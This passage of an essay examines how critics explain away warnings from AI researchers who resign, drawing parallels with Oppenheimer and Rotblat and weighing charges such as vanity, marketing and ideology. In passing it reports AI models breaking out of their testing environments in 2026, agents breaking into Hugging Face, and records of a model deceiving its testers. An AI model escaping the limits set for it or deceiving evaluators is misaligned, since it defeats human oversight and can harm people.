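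| Reframing | It holds only if the person | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Disloyalty | Serves a hostile government or group | Secret contacts or payments |
| Vanity | Wants credit or fame, whatever the danger | Publicity that does nothing for the warning |
| Marketing | Is helping the company to promote itself | Plans shared with the company, or a later reward |
| A rival's interest | Gains when the old employer suffers | A job arranged beforehand, or criticism that spares the new employer |
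| Ideology | Would hold the belief whatever he saw at work | A belief that never changes with the evidence |
| Convenience | Would have left at that time anyway | Retirement plans, vested shares or a job offer |
| Complicity | Knew of the danger and kept quiet for pay | Old messages or minutes |
| Fear sells | Has an audience because the message is frightening | Equally frightening false claims that spread as far |

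### Disloyalty

A foreign agent would try to slow his host country's weapons work whether or not the weapons endangered the world, so proof of disloyalty would be a good reason to discount a warning. Security officers suspected Rotblat of spying when he asked to leave Los Alamos, and William Borden told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The dossier on Rotblat was specific enough to check, and he could show that much of it was invented.

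The charge of spying also fits badly with leaving, because a spy needs access. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviets, stayed there until 1946. William Borden alleged that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, but that would not explain why the seven colleagues who met with Oppenheimer in October 1949 gave the same advice on the hydrogen bomb as he did.

Stanislaw Ulam, who helped find the hydrogen bomb design that worked, suggested a less sinister motive in an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project. He said Oppenheimer had led one revolution in weapons and that revolutionaries often dislike the next one. Unlike most critics who explain departures away, Ulam immediately called this speculation and asked how anyone can know other people's motives.

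### Vanity

In June 2023, a month after Hinton left Google, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI researchers of boasting about their work by confessing to it. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's supposed reply to Oppenheimer's guilt about the bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He added that President Truman had been harsher, saying, "Don't let that crybaby in here again."

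Andreessen gives no source for the joke he attributes to von Neumann. Ulam, an old friend of von Neumann, said that von Neumann didn't especially like Oppenheimer but testified very objectively at the 1954 hearing. If von Neumann did make the joke, he evidently didn't base his testimony on it.

Truman's remark is better documented, though not in Andreessen's wording. The historian Bill Black traced it in Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023). Oppenheimer met Truman on 25 October 1945, hoping for international control of atomic energy, and said something about blood on hands. The earliest account is a memo Truman wrote about six months later, complaining of a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the meeting wringing his hands. In December 1946 Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission he had answered that the blood was on Truman's hands and that Oppenheimer should let him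 worry about it. The story that Truman ordered that Oppenheimer never be brought back comes from the diplomat Dean Acheson, who told it to a newspaper in 1969 and said, apparently wrongly, that he had been at the meeting. Andreessen's sentence seems to combine "cry baby" from Truman's memo with the order from Acheson's story.

Black also doubts that anyone knows whose hands Oppenheimer meant. Oppenheimer may have said "we", as he does in a biography whose author had interviewed him, or he may have been describing how other scientists felt. Truman could have mistaken a remark about colleagues for a personal confession.

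The charge of vanity still has some support. Physics Today notes that Oppenheimer often claimed not to want the title of father of the atomic bomb, yet after Hiroshima was frequently proud of his role. He could have felt both guilt and pride about the work. Black thinks Truman resented the confession because taking the blame also meant taking the credit, which Truman wanted for himself. If so, Truman had the same motive that von Neumann's joke attributes to Oppenheimer.

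Truman also asked Oppenheimer when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said he didn't know, and Truman said, "Never." The Soviets tested one less than four years later. Even if Oppenheimer had been showing off, he was right to worry about an arms race.

Andreessen told his readers to watch what people who build AI do rather than what they say. This is good advice, and close to the theory of costly signals, but it favours people who leave, because a researcher who gives up work he calls dangerous has acted on his words, while one who carries on may be boasting. Hinton had just left, and Andreessen's essay links to an article about his departure, but it makes no exception for him.

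A newer version of the charge is that leavers want fame. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* listed his interviews and said he would have more career options than he'd had the week before. He probably would, but the work he said he might do next, independent commentary or a job with an auditor or regulator, would probably pay much less than research at Anthropic. He also hadn't been building an audience. According to the blogger Alberto, Coxon had never posted on X before he announced his resignation there.

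### Marketing

Andreessen took a second explanation from the economics of Prohibition. Devout Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining society, and bootleggers supported the ban because they made money from illegal sales. In his comparison, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that kept out new competitors. A reader of Newport's blog replied to a similar claim that the cost of building AI already keeps most competitors out, so regulation would add little. Another reader answered that a start-up can rent computers more easily than it can build a legal department.

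After Coxon resigned, some people claimed that his exit was a stunt to help Anthropic sell its shares to the public. It is hard to find anyone prominent who made this claim under their own name. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, mentions unnamed sceptics who think AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) cites the accusation about the share sale from LinkedIn, also without naming who made it. The accusation is still worth answering because a quarter of Americans told pollsters that AI leaders' warnings are marketing.

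The timing does look suspicious. The company's prospectus for investors was due about three weeks after Coxon resigned, and its investor meetings were due in mid-October. State of AI also accepts that talk of catastrophe had been good for Anthropic for five years, because it set the company apart as the careful one.

But a company is legally liable for how its prospectus describes its risks, and its officers and directors sign the document. If Anthropic repeated Hubinger's 10% estimate there, anyone who later sued could use it as a written admission. If it played the danger down, the head of its own alignment research would be publicly contradicting the filing. State of AI argues that no bank preparing a share sale would want that choice, and that companies pay to suppress headlines like these. Coxon had also given up the shares that would have let him profit from a successful stunt.

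State of AI also argues, less convincingly, that Anthropic's silence in the first days was a sign that events had surprised the company. Companies about to sell shares usually say as little as possible, so Anthropic might have been just as quiet if it had planned the events.

Anthropic could also have benefited by accident, if the publicity convinced some investors that its technology was powerful. That wouldn't make Coxon any less sincere, because he doesn't control who profits from what he says.

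### A rival's interest

Alberto complains that the news mostly covers people who leave one AI company for another. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found start-ups. Andrej Karpathy went from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Alberto thinks the companies began in a similar way, since OpenAI's founders didn't want DeepMind to win, Anthropic's didn't want OpenAI to win, and xAI's didn't want Anthropic to win.

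A new job at a competitor, such as Leike's at Anthropic, gives a person a reason to criticise his old employer, but it can't show that he criticised it for that reason. An observer would learn more by asking whether he holds his new employer to the same standard.

Coxon didn't join a competitor, but he still owned OpenAI shares. A suspicious reader could point to his remark to Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which helped it justify pushing ahead. The remark does sound favorable to OpenAI, but his resignation post had attacked both companies.

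### Ideology

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, was more interested in Coxon's colleagues than in Coxon. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Such a program becomes dangerous when engineers give it hacking tools, remove most of the safety checks and let it run for days without supervision. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on these systems and lose almost none of their expected revenue.

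He wasn't certain why they don't stop, but he guessed that many people at these companies share what the writer Adam Becker calls an ideology of technological salvation. They expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it, and see themselves as something like prophets. Karpf similarly reports, in *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, that believers speak of a "digital god" in unguarded moments, and Andreessen called the fear of AI an apocalypse cult.

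Critics who make this charge, unlike those who make the marketing charge, accept that people mean what they say. The charge depends on whether those people would still believe it if the evidence were different. It has some force against the safety researchers who believed it before they worked at a lab, but less against Coxon, who became frightened on the job. Newport's guess explains why people join Anthropic much better than why they resign, because someone who believes superintelligence will bring salvation ought to stay and help build it.

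Newport's claim about revenue is easier to test than his claim about belief. If agents that run unsupervised for days earn a lot of money, the commercial pressure that Samuel Marks described would explain why companies build them. Newport also overstated his case. The two employees he quoted were warning people about their company's technology, not threatening to kill anybody, and neither called it a weapon.

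deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, traces excitement about AI to dissatisfaction with modern life and to a natural tendency to think that one's own time is the most important in history. He points out that everyone who predicted the end times before was wrong, and that they too thought they were the exception. This is a fair reason to start with a low estimate. But it counts equally against a street preacher and an engineer who has inspected a dam, so it can't replace looking at the dam.

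### Convenience and complicity

Mills remarked that people who left Google had presumably received their stock, which is a mild way of charging that leaving was convenient for them. Hinton partly admits that it was for him. The charge means his departure is not good evidence of his sincerity, but it doesn't count against his warning, which he had begun to give while still at Google.

Some critics accuse the people now giving warnings of complicity, because they helped build the danger and spoke too late. Meredith Whittaker made part of this charge when she complained that Hinton had not supported colleagues who took risks at Google before he did. The charge may well be right as moral criticism.

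When critics object that a departing researcher should have spoken sooner, they mostly give people a reason to doubt what he said before he left, not the warning itself. Suppose he knew about a danger for three years and said nothing about it because he wanted his salary. He has shown that money can keep him quiet, so people should distrust any reassurances he gave in those years. They have much less reason to distrust what he says after the salary stops. If he didn't see the danger until recently, the delay shows poor foresight, which is a reason to question his judgement but not his honesty.

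### Fear sells

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, discussed Coxon's resignation two days later in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, security breaches and AI's new mathematical results had dried the ground during 2026 before Coxon struck another. He wrote that fear is the simplest story, "the one people cannot look away from".

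He is explaining why the warning spread, and he says Coxon gave it sincerely. He criticises people who combed through Coxon's account data and personal life for something to use against him. He suspects that Coxon told safety groups beforehand and asked them to share the post, and he notes that Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. But he calls this normal publicity and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected such a response. Coxon similarly told Wired that his reach was mostly due to timing.

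Lambert and his friends outside the labs think people at OpenAI, and especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their picture of technical progress. The impressions of a group of friends are weak evidence. His more interesting explanation is that many of these researchers bet on AI early, when few others did, and were repeatedly right, so they may trust their next forecast more than they should.

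Lambert then disputes the forecast itself, which he can do without questioning anyone's motives. Researchers who fear a sudden loss of control expect AI to improve itself faster and faster. Lambert expects smaller gains, because people and organisations will still slow the work down and because models that are superhuman at mathematics remain weak at intuition and creativity. METR later found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which is some evidence against his view, though he never claimed that AI would be no help. A reader of his newsletter objected that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had caused a serious loss of control without any self-improvement.

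### Explanations that cannot all be true

Some of these explanations contradict each other. If Coxon's exit was a stunt for Anthropic, he wasn't damaging Anthropic to help OpenAI. A company that talks about extinction to raise its share price is pursuing its commercial interest, but Newport says the companies are acting outside theirs. A stunt also doesn't require the sincere belief that a cult member has.

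Critics can disagree with one another, and people can leave for different reasons. But a reader makes a mistake if he finds all the explanations plausible for the same person and feels more certain with each one he hears. If he gives a 40% chance that the departure was a stunt for Anthropic and another 40% that it was a favour to OpenAI, he has only 20% left for ideology, exhaustion and honest fear together.

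Andreessen comes close to this problem within a single essay. He says the believers would pass a lie detector test, then suggests that some are boasting and others are in it for the money. He counts people as paid if they receive a salary or grants from a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet for attacking AI. In his account, researchers who build AI and warn about it are claiming credit, while those who study its risks instead "are paid to be doomers". Nearly everyone who knows enough to give a useful warning falls into one of these groups.

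### When leaving and staying both count against a person

Critics can dismiss a warning whether the person giving it stays or resigns. They can say that Hubinger would resign if he really feared extinction, and that Coxon, who did resign, wants attention. They can also call Coxon complicit for speaking after three years, but if he had spoken in his first week, they could have said he had no evidence. Newport described the posts by Hubinger and Marks, who had stayed and admitted their fears, as bragging.

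A critic may consistently dislike both choices. But he can't treat both as evidence of the same bad faith, because his opinion of everyone who warns has to be an average of his opinions of those who leave and those who stay:

P(bad faith) = P(left) × P(bad faith | left) + P(stayed) × P(bad faith | stayed)

Suppose a critic thinks that 40% of insiders who give warnings are acting in bad faith, and that one in ten of all insiders who give warnings leaves. If he thinks 60% of those who leave are acting in bad faith, he must think the same of only about 38% of those who stay. Learning that someone stayed should therefore make him trust that person slightly more. If he becomes more suspicious whether the person leaves or stays, something other than that choice is making him suspicious.

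One way to expose this is to ask the critic what an honest and frightened insider would do. Andreessen's advice to watch people's actions implies that such a person would stop building AI. A critic who can't describe anything that would count as good faith has given a reason to ignore all insiders, and that reason doesn't depend on anything about Coxon's resignation.

### Fair discounting and the genetic fallacy

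The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of its origin, when that origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Truman's "cry baby" memo shows how easily people can make it. Oppenheimer had written to Truman on 3 May 1946 to oppose a plan to test atomic bombs on warships, arguing that any ship an atomic bomb struck would obviously sink and that scientists could learn more about radiation damage from cheaper laboratory experiments. Truman sent the letter on to Acheson with a note about Oppenheimer's tears. Any competent physicist or naval officer could have assessed the arguments without knowing how Oppenheimer behaved in the Oval Office. Truman did ask Acheson to read the letter and discuss it with him, and the tests took place that July.

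A speaker's motive matters when people have to take his word. Coxon's statement that senior staff express fear in private is testimony, so it is reasonable to ask what he would gain by inventing it. But a bad motive can at most remove the warning's value as evidence. A listener who is certain that the speaker would have given the warning whether or not it was true should keep the estimate of the danger he had before hearing it. The motive is not evidence of safety, though people often feel reassured when they learn that someone who warned of a danger had a book to sell.

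Motives don't bear directly on a claim that others can check, such as David Parnas's argument that nobody could test the Star Wars software. Coxon made one partly checkable claim when he told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that doesn't happen, it won't refute him, because he was describing the fastest case.

Even checkable evidence can mislead when someone with a motive has selected it. A former employee might publish five genuine records of a model deceiving its testers and leave out a million in which it behaved well. Readers who knew he wanted to cause alarm would have good reason to ask for the rest of the records, but the five would still be genuine.

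### Critics with a stake, and supporters who ask too little

If safety researchers' fears should be discounted because of their salaries, Andreessen's confidence deserves the same treatment because of his investments. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that stands to profit if the AI companies it backs face few restrictions. The firm later re-released a conversation about his essay, which Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, described as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. The summary in a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) says that open markets rather than regulation should shape AI's future. The newsletter Disconnect pointed out that the firm had also been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency.

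They aren't a reason to ignore Andreessen's arguments. He admitted that he owed his readers arguments, writing that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, thought he never delivered them. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen answered the question with name-calling.

That is a little unfair, because Andreessen did offer two arguments. He said that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will, and he asked what observation could prove the fear wrong. That is a good question, and people who predict extinction still struggle to answer it. But his first argument has looked weaker since models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments in 2026. Lambert thinks the agents were only pursuing the tasks people had given them, using skills nobody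 knew they had. Even on that reading, they differed from a toaster because they pursued those tasks past the limits their makers had set.

Lambert acknowledges that he has a stake too. He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and expects governments to restrict them severely if somebody uses one in an attack. That may incline him to play down the risk of extinction, but readers can judge his argument about self-improvement for themselves.

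People who agree with a warning can also commit the genetic fallacy, by accepting a claim because of who makes it. Ulam thought Edward Teller had done himself tremendous harm by testifying against Oppenheimer, because in the public's eyes "martyrs are always right". In September 2026, Huamani reports, Senator Bernie Sanders supported a pause by saying that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity. Their opinion is some evidence, because they know the technology. But other people who build it disagree, and an appeal to the builders' authority has to count their views too.

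Alberto goes further and writes that there are many people like Coxon, who is "in the majority", but that readers don't hear about them because journalists prefer stories about people who change companies. He cites posts by four employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the missing stories are evidence of hidden departures, as he suggests, then he would be proved right whether many people resigned or few did. Critics make the same mistake when they hold both leaving and staying against a person. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the labs shares Coxon's views, but he isn't sure it is a majority.
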